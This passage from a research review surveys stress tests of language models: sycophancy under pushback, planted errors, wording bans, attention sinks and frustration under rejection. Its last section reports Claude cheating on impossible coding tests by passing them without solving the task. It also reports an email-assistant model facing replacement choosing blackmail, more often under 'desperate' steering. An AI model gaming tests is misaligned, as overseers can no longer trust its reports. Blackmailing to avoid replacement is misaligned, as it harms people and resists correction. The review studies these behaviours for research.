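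A simpler explanation is that an instruction to trust the user has probably already moved the model closer to answering New York, even when it still answers Paris, so a small push will change more answers. Comparing cases in which the model's initial preference for Paris was equally strong would help separate the two explanations.

In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to make models follow the passage. They selected cases where a model had kept its remembered answer although the passage gave another, then steered the model with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into more interpretable parts. On one dataset, adding worked examples to the prompt made Gemma-2-9B follow the passage in 13.7% of these cases, while an earlier method that steers many features did so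 in 69.5%. Steering with just eight chosen features worked better than either method.

However, the passages came from existing datasets that replace the correct answer with a substitute, so a model succeeded by repeating the substitute. Following the passage is useful when it is newer or more reliable than the model's training data, but harmful when it is wrong.

### Conflicts within training data and within a prompt

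The training data may contain incompatible facts. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four small models on biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half the people had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as where the person went to university. They also trained a second copy of each model on only one version of every biography.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the logit lens showed both copies' predictions becoming more certain through the middle layers. From about layer 40, the predictions of the copy without conflicts became still more certain, while those of the other became less certain. The other three models showed the same late split. Some uncertainty is appropriate when a model has learned two equally supported answers. It is more surprising that the competing answer has so little effect until the last few layers.

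To find the parts responsible, Pham and colleagues patched activations from the copy without conflicts into the copy with them. Patching the most effective single attention layer changed 21% to 67% of the answers, depending on the model. Patching 30 selected attention heads across the network changed 68% to 98%. With real people and events, patching the same number of heads changed only 35% to 61%, perhaps because those facts appeared many times in the models' original training data. The researchers found no small set of heads that determined the answer in every conflict, so the competing facts may reach the output by separate routes.

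A prompt can also contain conflicting examples. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) had models infer a rule, such as addition, from several worked examples, one of which followed a different rule, such as multiplication. The conflicting example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58 points. When it turned a correct answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the model had used the conflicting example's rule 81% of the time. Probes could detect both rules from the early and middle layers onwards, but the logit lens showed a strong preference between them only in late layers. Switching off a few attention heads improved accuracy by more than 10%, so those heads contributed to the failure.

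### Pushback and reasonable updating

A user who questions an answer may be giving the model evidence, if people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that an objection justifies:

odds(right | objection) = odds(right) × P(objection | right) / P(objection | wrong)

Suppose users object to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones. If a model is 90% sure of its answer, an objection should lower its odds from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so it should be 75% sure and keep the answer. If it is 60% sure, its confidence should fall to 33%, so it should switch on a yes-or-no question. An objection can also prompt the model to redo the calculation, which may uncover a mistake. Changing an answer is inconsistent when the model was confident, the user gave no evidence and rechecking found no error. If a tester objects to every answer, the objections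 carry no information, although the model may not know this.

Measuring the effect of an objection requires a control, as with any flip rate. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with and without the objection and asked for a new answer in both. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection. Without this control, researchers would have attributed those changes to the objection.

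The wording of the objection also mattered across the ten models they compared. On moral questions, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user disputed the answer without offering another. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively. The models most affected by one kind of objection were not generally those most affected by the other.

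On average, the effect was nearly 40 points larger on questions where a model's earlier answers had been divided than on those where they had all agreed. A model that updated reasonably would show roughly this pattern. But even on questions where Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same answer all 21 times, it changed its verdict 17.5 points more often than in the control. In one such case, it had judged that pouring water on an open wound to clean it was acceptable, then called this wrong after the user disagreed.

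Unlike moral questions, arithmetic has agreed answers to score against. When a user objected to Claude Sonnet 4.6's arithmetic, it abandoned wrong answers much more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points when the user gave no alternative. Sonnet wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies when there was no objection. Under most of the objections it did so in 70% to 91% of replies, and 85% to 94% of the replies with calculations ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated the opposite answer, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Measuring only how often a model changes its answer would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's mistakes.

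### How often pushback corrects a wrong answer

Small models seldom correct a wrong answer after an objection. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged answers to trivia questions with four scripted messages, including the "Are you sure?" reply quoted earlier. Qwen2.5-1.5B changed 41.8% of its right answers to wrong ones, and Llama-3.2-1B changed 43.1%. The models corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers, respectively.

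Changing a wrong answer to the right one is harder than the reverse, because a trivia question has many wrong answers and usually one right one, which the model may not know. Even so, if Qwen began with half its answers right, challenging every answer would lower its accuracy to about 35%. At these rates, the challenges would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 23% of its answers were right to begin with. The study had no control that simply asked for a new answer, so the objection may not have caused every change.

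Aamir and Bin Adil also looked for a direction in the activations that would predict when a model was about to give in. An early probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on its training data, but on new questions the best scores were only 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. The same method perfectly detected whether the prompt contained an objection.

Models are much more likely to correct a wrong answer when they are given evidence for the right one. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) challenged right answers by suggesting a wrong one, and responded to wrong answers with a note supporting the right one. The table shows results averaged across four question sets.

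| Model | Right to wrong after a suggestion | Wrong to right after a note | Wrong to right when the note is the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to evidence. On a fact-checking task, such training reduced the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced the rate at which the model corrected itself after seeing evidence by about 50 points. Training the model both to resist pressure and to accept evidence worked better, though not on every task. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same attention heads and neurons contributed to both behaviours, which may explain the trade-off.

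The notes always supported the correct answer, so a model that accepted every note would appear to be good at updating. A stricter test would include misleading or irrelevant notes.

Models that seem to defer to the user may sometimes be adopting an answer only because it appears in the text. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that a wrong answer in the prompt changed the model's answer 91.6% of the time when no speaker was given, compared with 51.3% when it came from one named speaker. Models similarly continued a pattern of earlier replies in Camassa and Shiller's experiments.

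### Errors planted in the reasoning

A tester can also put a false statement in the model's own working. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to school arithmetic problems and asked the models to finish them. They tested five kinds of change on 100 problems each, comparing the altered solution with the original. The table shows average accuracy.

| Change to the partial solution | Original | Altered |
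|---|---|---|
| An arithmetic error | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| Different units | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| A false equation attributed to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 97.8% | 97.4% |

Arithmetic errors did the most harm, mainly in small models. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98% with the original solutions and 99% with the errors. In one problem, the planted step was 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the planted step was 40 − 7 = 89, and Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used 33. Copying such an error is not reasonable updating, because the problem contains the numbers needed to correct it.

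The unit results are harder to interpret. The altered solutions were mathematically correct, and Aravindan and Kejriwal note that many of the questions did not specify a unit. For those questions, an answer of 14,400 seconds may be as good as 4 hours, even though the scoring program accepts only "4".

When an error has been planted in a reasoning trace, a correct final answer does not prove that the model noticed it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore separates replies that point out the error from those that continue with the right number without mentioning it.

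A derivation planted in the conversation can also make a model defend a mistake. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an earlier answer containing a full derivation with one error, followed by an objection from the user. Under two kinds of objection, including the derivation reduced the effect of pushback by 29 and 41 percentage points compared with stating the same wrong answer alone. Sonnet still corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of its replies, and abandoned a correct derivation in only 6% and 4%. The experiment covered only 21 combinations of problem length and threshold, and a correct derivation no longer clearly protected the answer on new problems.

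## Small wording bans and endlessly repeated words

Some stress prompts give a model an obvious reason to go wrong, such as a missing number, a false claim or an objection. Two other kinds look harmless. One asks an ordinary question and forbids commas in the answer. The model still answers the question and obeys the rule, but its answer can shrink to less than half the usual length, which needs explaining. The other asks the model to repeat a single word. After hundreds of copies, part of the network responds to the middle of the text as if it were the beginning, and the model starts writing about something else.

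### An answer without commas

*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models on 40 requests, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms", with and without a wording ban. Six of the eight bans each covered one item: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or linking words such as "however". The other two banned commas together with either colons or lists. A judge model saw both answers side by side, in random order, and scored each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness. The table shows the average over all eight bans, with GPT-4o as the judge.

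| Model | Change in comprehensiveness | Ordinary answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | −37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | −37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −48.1% | 99.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 14% to 48% because Mistral's loss was only 14.2% when GPT-4o-mini was used as a second judge. The larger Llama model lost more than the smaller one. All seven models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

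Ten human evaluators also compared answers from three of the models and found almost the same losses as GPT-4o did. Their ratings show that the answers contained less. Because the evaluators did not know about the bans, the ratings do not show whether someone who had asked for an answer without commas would have been disappointed.

### How much content disappears

The shorter answers also contained fewer facts. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o list the factual claims in ordinary answers to eight of the questions, then look for each claim in the answers written under a ban. It found only 49.8% of them.

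This comparison lacks a control. Two ordinary answers to the same question would also differ in their claims, because the model samples each answer afresh. Under the list ban, Mistral's answers were slightly longer than usual, and both GPT judges scored them within 5% of the ordinary ones, yet they contained only 59% of the original claims. Much of the measured loss may therefore be normal variation between answers. Some of it must come from the bans, since Qwen2.5's answers under the comma ban kept only 34% of the claims and were about a tenth as long.

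### Writing first and removing the commas later

The models may be unable to write a long answer without commas. In a two-pass test, three models answered ten questions freely, then rewrote their answers under a ban on commas or "the". The table shows the length of the rewrites as a percentage of the originals.

| Model | Ban in the original prompt | Answer first, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 96% |
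| Mistral-7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 59% |

Qwen's ordinary explanation of how vaccines work had 402 words. With "the" banned from the start, it wrote only 55 words, but when it rewrote its ordinary answer without "the", it wrote 323. Llama and Mistral could clearly write at length under both the ban on "the" and the ban on commas. Qwen's rewrites without commas were only 40% as long as the originals, so it may also have some difficulty writing without them.

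The rewriting prompt also told the model to stay comprehensive, while the original prompt contained only the question and the ban. A fairer comparison would add the same instruction to the original prompt. If that alone restored the missing length, the models would have needed only to be told how much detail the user wanted.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tested whether long text without commas or "the" is so unusual that a model would avoid it. They used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. Under the matching base models, the rewritten answers had 1.15 times the perplexity of ordinary answers for Llama and 1.51 times for Mistral, so the text was not especially unusual for those two. For Qwen, the ratio was 2.54.

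Qwen's short answers had slightly higher perplexity than its rewrites (5.6 versus 5.1). The researchers take this as strong evidence that the model was not falling back on more probable text. But the comparison is hard to interpret, because the later tokens of a long answer are usually easier to predict than the first ones, which lowers the average perplexity of long texts.

### Predicting the length before the answer begins

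If a model settles on a short answer in advance, its activations at the end of the prompt should predict the length. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained probes to make this prediction and scored them with R², which compares the probe's errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the actual length of answer i, ŷᵢ is the predicted length, and ȳ is the average length. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, always guessing the average gives 0, and worse predictions give a negative value. The best probe for each of five instruction-tuned models scored from 0.51 for Mistral to 0.94 for Qwen3-30B.

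These scores are less impressive than they look, because the probes were trained and tested on a mix of prompts with and without bans. Suppose two ordinary answers have 400 and 500 words, and two answers under a ban have 100 and 200. A probe that detects only the ban could predict 450 words for the first two and 150 for the others. Each prediction would be off by 50 words, giving an R² of 0.9. If the ban shortened answers less, to 300 and 400 words, the same kind of probe would score 0.5.

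The example also explains why R² was higher in the models that collapsed more (the correlation across the five models was 0.92). Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues treat this correlation as support for their explanation, but a probe that only recognised the ban would produce it too. A much better test would be whether the probe can predict which answers will be longer among prompts with the same ban.

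The probes scored negatively on two base models, −4.04 for Llama and −0.59 for Qwen2.5. But these probes had only 30 examples, compared with 120 for the tuned models. A probe with thousands of weights and so few examples can easily fail even when the activations contain the information.

### Did instruction tuning cause it?

Base models lost little on average, which is the most important evidence against a general weakness of language models. The results for individual bans are more mixed. The table shows the percentage change in comprehensiveness, as judged by GPT-4o, for the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models.

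| Ban | Llama-3.1-8B: base / tuned | Mistral-7B: base / tuned | Qwen2.5-7B: base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | −18 / −31 | −8 / −24 | −2 / −71 |
| "The" | −23 / −24 | −24 / −20 | +5 / −51 |
| Lists | +12 / −17 | −6 / −3 | +16 / −18 |
| All eight bans | −8 / −26 | −11 / −17 | +7 / −48 |

Tuning greatly changed how much the bans harmed Qwen's answers. But in Llama and Mistral, banning "the" did about as much harm before tuning as after. The base Llama model's average looks better partly because the list ban improved its answers, perhaps by making them ramble less.

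A base model may also treat the ban as more text to continue and ignore it, in which case we wouldn't expect it to write less. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report how often two of the tuned models followed each ban, but the comparison needs the same figures for the base models. The results suggest that tuning makes the problem worse, and much worse in Qwen, but they don't show that the problem starts with tuning.

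### A planning failure or a request for brevity?

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the collapse a planning failure. They argue that instruction tuning teaches a model a few templates for a good answer, such as a heading followed by a numbered list. A ban blocks the template, and the model falls back on a minimal answer even though it could write a better one.

The semicolon ban fits this account poorly. An explanation of gradient descent rarely needs a semicolon, so the models could still use their usual template. Yet in the sample used to count claims, Llama's answers shrank to 54% of their usual length and Qwen's to 31%. The models may instead respond to a punctuation rule as they would to a request for something short and plain.

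Another of their prompts told models not to open with phrases such as "Certainly!" and to start directly with the first substantive sentence. Qwen's average answer fell from 448 words to 113. The researchers suggest that the friendly opening triggers the detailed template, so banning the opening also removes the template. But the ordinary Qwen answer they print, about vaccines, begins "Vaccines work by stimulating the immune system", so the rule would have allowed it unchanged. "Start directly" could also be read as a request to get to the point.

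Brevity does not explain everything either. An instruction to keep a strictly professional tone lowered comprehensiveness by 13% in Llama and 20% in Qwen, and people don't usually ask for formality when they want a shorter answer.

Both explanations predict that the model will commit to a short answer early and that it can write a longer one when asked, so the existing tests can't distinguish them. Adding "give as much detail as you would without this rule" to the original prompt could distinguish them. If the answers stayed short, the case for a planning failure would be much stronger. If they returned to full length, the models would have misjudged what the user wanted, which is a more ordinary failure and far easier to correct.

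### Scoring answers separately or side by side

The measured size of the collapse also depends on whether the judge scores answers alone or side by side. The bans lowered the quality of Llama-3.1-8B's answers by an average of 3.5% when GPT-4o-mini scored them one at a time, and by 23.4% when it scored each one beside the answer written without a ban. A short answer scored alone may seem to have no faults, because every sentence is accurate and there is no fuller answer to show what is missing.

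This is a useful warning for anyone who tests a model under a house style, but the two scores measured different things. In separate scoring, the judge rated informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, with instructions to ignore formatting. In side-by-side scoring, the judge rated comprehensiveness and usefulness, with instructions to use the full scale and count "structured explanation" as a merit. That difference may explain why the list ban didn't lower scores in separate scoring but lowered them by 12.9% side by side.

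Scoring two answers together can also exaggerate the difference between them. Llama's ordinary answers averaged 8.54 when scored alone and 9.22 when scored beside a shorter answer. The true loss is hard to state as a single percentage. Using the same questions in both formats would show how much of the gap comes from the comparison.

### Attention sinks

A model asked to repeat a word endlessly may stop, and no interpretation of the user's wishes explains why. In one example, LLaMA-1 stopped repeating "poem" and began a paragraph about the United States in the 19th century. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trace this behaviour to how attention treats the first token of a text.

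At each token, an attention head gives a weight to that token and to every earlier one, then takes a weighted average of the information they hold:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ scores how well token j matches what the head looks for at token i, and vⱼ is a list of numbers, called a value, that token j supplies. The sums include only tokens up to i, because the model can't use later ones. The weights αᵢⱼ always add up to 1.

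A head therefore has to put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. Most language models put much of this spare weight on the first token, which contributes little to the average. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Sinks seem to help models generate fluent text.

### How a repeated word can look like the start of a text

To make the first token a sink, the network has to detect which token comes first. The steps below describe how this works in LLaMA-2, the model Yona and colleagues studied most closely.

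1. The heads in the first attention layer favour tokens other than the current one. The first token has no others to attend to, so all its weight stays on itself and its output is its own value, unmixed with anything else.
2. A later part of the network responds to this unmixed output. A few "sink neurons" add very large numbers to the token's activations.
3. These large activations draw attention from the layers that follow, which makes the token a sink.

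When a word is repeated many times in a row, an attention head produces nearly the same output as it would for that word alone. Every copy has the same value, so their average is that value however the head weights them. Only the words before the run can change the output, and their influence shrinks as the run grows.

Suppose a five-token instruction comes before the run, and a head gives each of its tokens ten times the weight of a copy. With 20 copies, the instruction gets 50/70 of the weight, or 71%. With 1,000 copies, it gets 50/1,050, or about 5%. The output at the last copy is then almost the same as if the text contained only that word. The sink neurons respond to the repeated tokens, which become sinks and get far too much attention in later layers.

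The positional encoding, which marks each token's position, does not prevent this, because it affects only the scores. It can change how much weight each copy gets, but the copies still have the same value. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the number of copies grows without limit, the network's state at the last copy approaches its state for a single copy on its own.

### What happens when the sink neurons are disabled

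To test whether the sink neurons caused the unusually large activations, the researchers set the neurons' output to zero. The activations shrank at both the first token and the repeated tokens, so the same neurons were responsible for both.

They then tried a more selective patch, which leaves the first token alone but holds a sink neuron at its normal, inactive level everywhere else. With the patch, LLaMA-1 continued to repeat the word in their examples. LLaMA-2's scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than one point. Mistral lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on each, and LLaMA-1 lost 1.8 points on one.

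There is strong evidence that these neurons create the large activations. The evidence that large activations lead to unrelated text is weaker, consisting of a few printed examples with no count of how often the patch restored correct repetition. Some words, including "dust" and "bit", created no sinks in LLaMA-2 however often they were repeated. The number of copies needed varied from 450 in LLaMA-1 to 4,000 in Llama-3-8B, and the first layer's preference for other tokens appeared only in LLaMA-2.

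In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a token attracts attention when its value is not mixed with those of other tokens. In five open models, including LLaMA-2, they forced the 16th token of ordinary sentences to attend only to itself, then counted the heads in which later tokens gave it more than 30% of their attention on average. The share of such heads rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Changing the first token's position code did not substantially reduce the share of heads that attended to it this strongly in any model, and in Mistral-7B that share rose from 3% to 15%.

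The experiments also used sequences of 64 identical tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, the large activations appeared at every position, and inserting a different token near the start removed them from every later position. These results were consistent in three of the five models but depended on the choice of words in Mistral and Pythia. The experiments support the account of how sinks form, but they did not test whether the models then generated the wrong text.

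### Thirty copies and a new sentence

In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) tested much shorter runs, putting up to 30 copies of a word in a prompt and measuring the probability that the model would produce it next. Immediately after the run, more copies made the word more probable in the three models tested, until the effect levelled off at about 20 copies.

The result changed when the run of repeated words was followed by a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is". In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability of the repeated word was 22% after three copies and 6.5% after 30. Wang reports a drop from the peak in all 13 models tested, but that drop can't be negative, because the peak is the highest point on a curve that includes the 30-copy result. The average curves are better evidence. In 12 of the 13 models, they peaked before 30 copies and then fell.

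This is probably a different effect from the one Yona and colleagues studied, which needed hundreds or thousands of copies. In three models, though, the total attention on the run grew with its length, from 11% to 47% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Wang did not test whether changing the attention restored the probability, and does not claim that sinks are the cause. In a test, the same repetition can make a word more likely at one place in the prompt and less likely a sentence later.

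### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, the question of whether there is a seahorse emoji sent several chatbots into a loop of wrong answers and corrections. There isn't one, but GPT-5 and Claude models answered that there was. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* describes ChatGPT's faltering answers to the question.

The programmer Theia Vogel investigated the seahorse emoji error with the logit lens, which shows the words that a model's intermediate layers favour. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes Vogel's suggestion that models treat the emoji as real because many people believe it exists, or because Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, includes so many other sea animals. A proposal to add a seahorse failed in 2018.

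*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a passage that explains why the model loops, when a false belief alone would produce only one confident wrong answer. To output an emoji, the network builds an internal state that resembles the vector for that emoji's token. Here it combines "seahorse" with "emoji", but no token matches the result. The final layer can only give high scores to the closest existing tokens, so the model outputs a different emoji. That emoji is then part of the text the model reads, so it can detect the mistake, apologise and try again, with the same result.

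This is a plausible account of how a model can prepare an answer that it can't write. But the logit lens can't show that the missing token causes the loop. One could test this by removing a real emoji's token from a model's vocabulary and asking for that emoji. If the model then looped in the same way, the missing token would be enough to explain the loop.

The careful reports of the seahorse problem date from 2025, and it is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 still have it. Developers can easily fix a model's answer to one famous question, so a correct answer now would not show that the underlying weakness is gone.

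Similar loops still occur in newer models. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's open Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. When the smallest model had to name the 88 constellations without reasoning first, it looped in seven of eight runs. In one run, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, and the other 41 were all "Volans". Wang's finding that consecutive copies make another copy more likely may help explain why such loops continue.

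Reversing the output of a single neuron stopped all 13 loops that this model had produced across the original test prompts. On new prompts, it only reduced loops from six to four in 96 runs, so the neuron did not control repetition in general. Small edits to all four Gemma models worked better overall, cutting loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new runs. In the 26-billion-parameter model, random edits of the same size worked about as well as the chosen ones.

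When allowed to write longer responses, the two largest models sometimes got into loops more like the seahorse one. One spent thousands of tokens proposing a title for an episode of *The Wire*, rejecting it and starting again. The edits reduced word-for-word repetition but often didn't stop this cycle. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the model lacks the fact needed to answer, which suppressing repetition can't supply.

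## Repeated rejection and impossible tasks

In the loop about *The Wire*, the model kept rejecting its own answers. A tester can create a similar cycle by setting an impossible task and telling the model to try again after every attempt. Some models then produce text that resembles human distress, with abject apologies, self-criticism and long strings of crying emojis. What such text reveals about the model is much less clear.

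### Rejecting every answer

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) measured how often nine models do this. Its main test uses number puzzles with no solution. In one, the model must get from 1/6 to 2/3 by adding 1/4, adding 1/6 and doubling, each exactly once, without passing through 1/3. None of the six possible orders ends at 2/3, even if 1/3 is allowed. In another, the model must make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100, and the prompt falsely states that the puzzle has a verified solution. Whatever the model answers, the user replies with something like "No, that's not right. Try again."

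Other conversations begin with a task the model can do, such as naming the capital of France, or with requests that real users had sent to chatbots. The user rejects those answers too. The conversations last three to eight turns, and in some the user is aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. Each model produced 4,000 responses.

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative sentence in each response and scored it from 0 to 10. A mild apology scores 1 or 2, "I give up" scores 3 or 4, and a complete breakdown scores 9 or 10. Soligo and colleagues count 5 or more as high frustration. When GPT-5-mini rescored 260 responses, 78% of its scores were within one point of the originals.

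The score reflects only the worst sentence, so a long response has more chances to score highly. Some scores also look wrong. On the requests from real users, the model OLMo's highest score was 5, apparently for the phrase "unbearable text mode" in a reply about fonts.

Google's Gemma-3-27B showed high frustration in 35% of its responses, averaged over all the conditions. The figure was over 70% in the eight-turn puzzle conversations, compared with under 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for its "astounding inability to solve this puzzle" but stayed coherent.

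The pattern also appears outside Google's models. In an earlier, informal version of the test, Microsoft's small Phi-4-multimodal model showed high frustration in 20% of its fifth-turn responses, compared with 34% for Gemma. The only feedback in that version was the word "Incorrect", so frustration can escalate even when the user isn't hostile.

### Why the frustration builds up

Failing at the puzzle is not enough to cause the escalation. When the user replied with "Okay" or "Continue", Gemma's average score on the impossible puzzles stayed at about 1.7. But these replies remove both the disapproval and the information that the answer was wrong, so this control can't separate the effects of the two. An automated message reporting a failed check would be a useful comparison.

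Gemma showed much less frustration when it couldn't see its own earlier replies. Soligo and colleagues kept the rejections but replaced each earlier reply with a note that it had been omitted. By the fifth turn, about 14% of responses showed high frustration, compared with about 80% when the replies were visible. Presenting the whole conversation as a single user message made little difference, with 77% of responses showing high frustration by the eighth turn. Gemma seems to continue the tone of the preceding text, much as Camassa and Shiller's models continued a pattern of earlier answers.

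Soligo and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. They took frustrated responses from 20 of Gemma's conversations, cut them off partway, had Claude reword them, and let each model continue. When the cut came before any emotional language, the tuned Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations, the base Gemma in 2%, and the tuned Qwen and OLMo in none. On ordinary questions, with the cut at the first emotional phrase, all three base models expressed high frustration, OLMo in 14% of continuations, Gemma in 8% and Qwen in 5%.

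This suggests that models learn to write this way from human text, and that later training strengthens the tendency in Gemma and weakens it in the other two. The comparison may somewhat exaggerate the difference. Claude reworded only the last reply, so the tuned Gemma, unlike the other models, was continuing a conversation mostly in its own style.

### Training on 280 pairs

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one in each pair marked as better. It adjusts the model's weights to make that response more probable relative to the other.

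To get calm responses from Gemma, Soligo and colleagues added reassurance to the puzzle prompts, such as telling the model that proving a puzzle impossible was also a win. Even then, 10.5% of the responses showed high frustration. The researchers selected calm responses, removed the reassurance from the prompts, and paired each with a more frustrated response to the same puzzle. One round of training on 280 pairs cut Gemma's rate of high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3%.

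Although the training used only number puzzles, Gemma also showed less frustration on factual questions and on requests from real users. Its scores on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding did not fall. Training it only to imitate 650 calm responses did not reduce the frustration, and training it on another set of calm examples slightly increased it. The second set also made Gemma's answers to simple questions about twice as long, which gave the judge more text that might contain a negative sentence.

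The preference-trained model did not reliably recover once the conversation contained extreme distress. When it had to continue from near the end of a very frustrated response, 38% of its continuations still showed high frustration, about the same share as for the base model.

### A calmer Gemma

In the 2026 LessWrong post *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, Dhoot and Shah repeated the rejection test on Gemma 4. Its frustration scores still rose over the conversation, but they were far below Gemma 3's and slightly above those of the other models. Dhoot and Shah also rewrote the model's first six replies to sound more frustrated. Gemma 3 continued in the same tone, but Gemma 4's scores dropped sharply in its next responses and stayed below the threshold for high frustration.

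Dhoot and Shah don't know what changed between the two versions. Gemma 4 can generate reasoning before it replies, which Gemma 3 can't, and reasoning made other models' answers more stable in several of the experiments described earlier. Google may also have changed the later stages of training. A finding of high frustration under rejection in one version of a model can't be assumed to hold for the next version, let alone for language models in general.

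Gemma 4's replies showed more frustration as the conversation went on, while its reasoning traces stayed detached and analytical. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both the replies and the reasoning traces. Dhoot and Shah warn that these results have wide margins of error.

### The "desperate" direction in Claude

Frustration scores measure only the text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal representations of emotion in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

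The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations, starting from the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The direction for an emotion e is:

vₑ = h̄ₑ − h̄

Here h̄ₑ is the average state over the stories for that emotion, and h̄ is the average over all the emotions. Subtracting h̄ removes what the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text.

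Researchers varied a single number in a prompt to check that the directions respond to more than emotional words. In the prompt, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rises towards a life-threatening level, the "afraid" direction becomes more active just before the model replies, and the "calm" direction becomes less active.

Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes programming tasks with impossible requirements. In one, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within a time limit that no general solution could meet. Activation of the "desperate" direction was low during the first attempt and rose after each failure. It peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, then fell once the shortcut passed the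 tests.

That is a correlation in one example, so the researchers also steered the model on a set of similar tasks. Steering with the "desperate" direction raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%, and steering with the "calm" direction lowered it.

In a similar experiment, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and could blackmail the person responsible. It chose blackmail in 22% of runs without steering. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, reports that steering with the "desperate" direction raised the rate to 72% and steering with the "calm" direction reduced it to zero.

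Suppressing the "calm" direction made the model cheat more, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but the written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. Because the researchers strengthened the "desperate" direction themselves, these cases show that it can change what the model does without changing its tone. They don't show how often that happens without steering.

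It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on desperation specifically. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the "desperate" direction, the words it made more likely included "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as "desperate". On a task with a tight time limit, urgency alone might encourage shortcuts. One could test this with a direction taken from stories about people who work calmly under time pressure.

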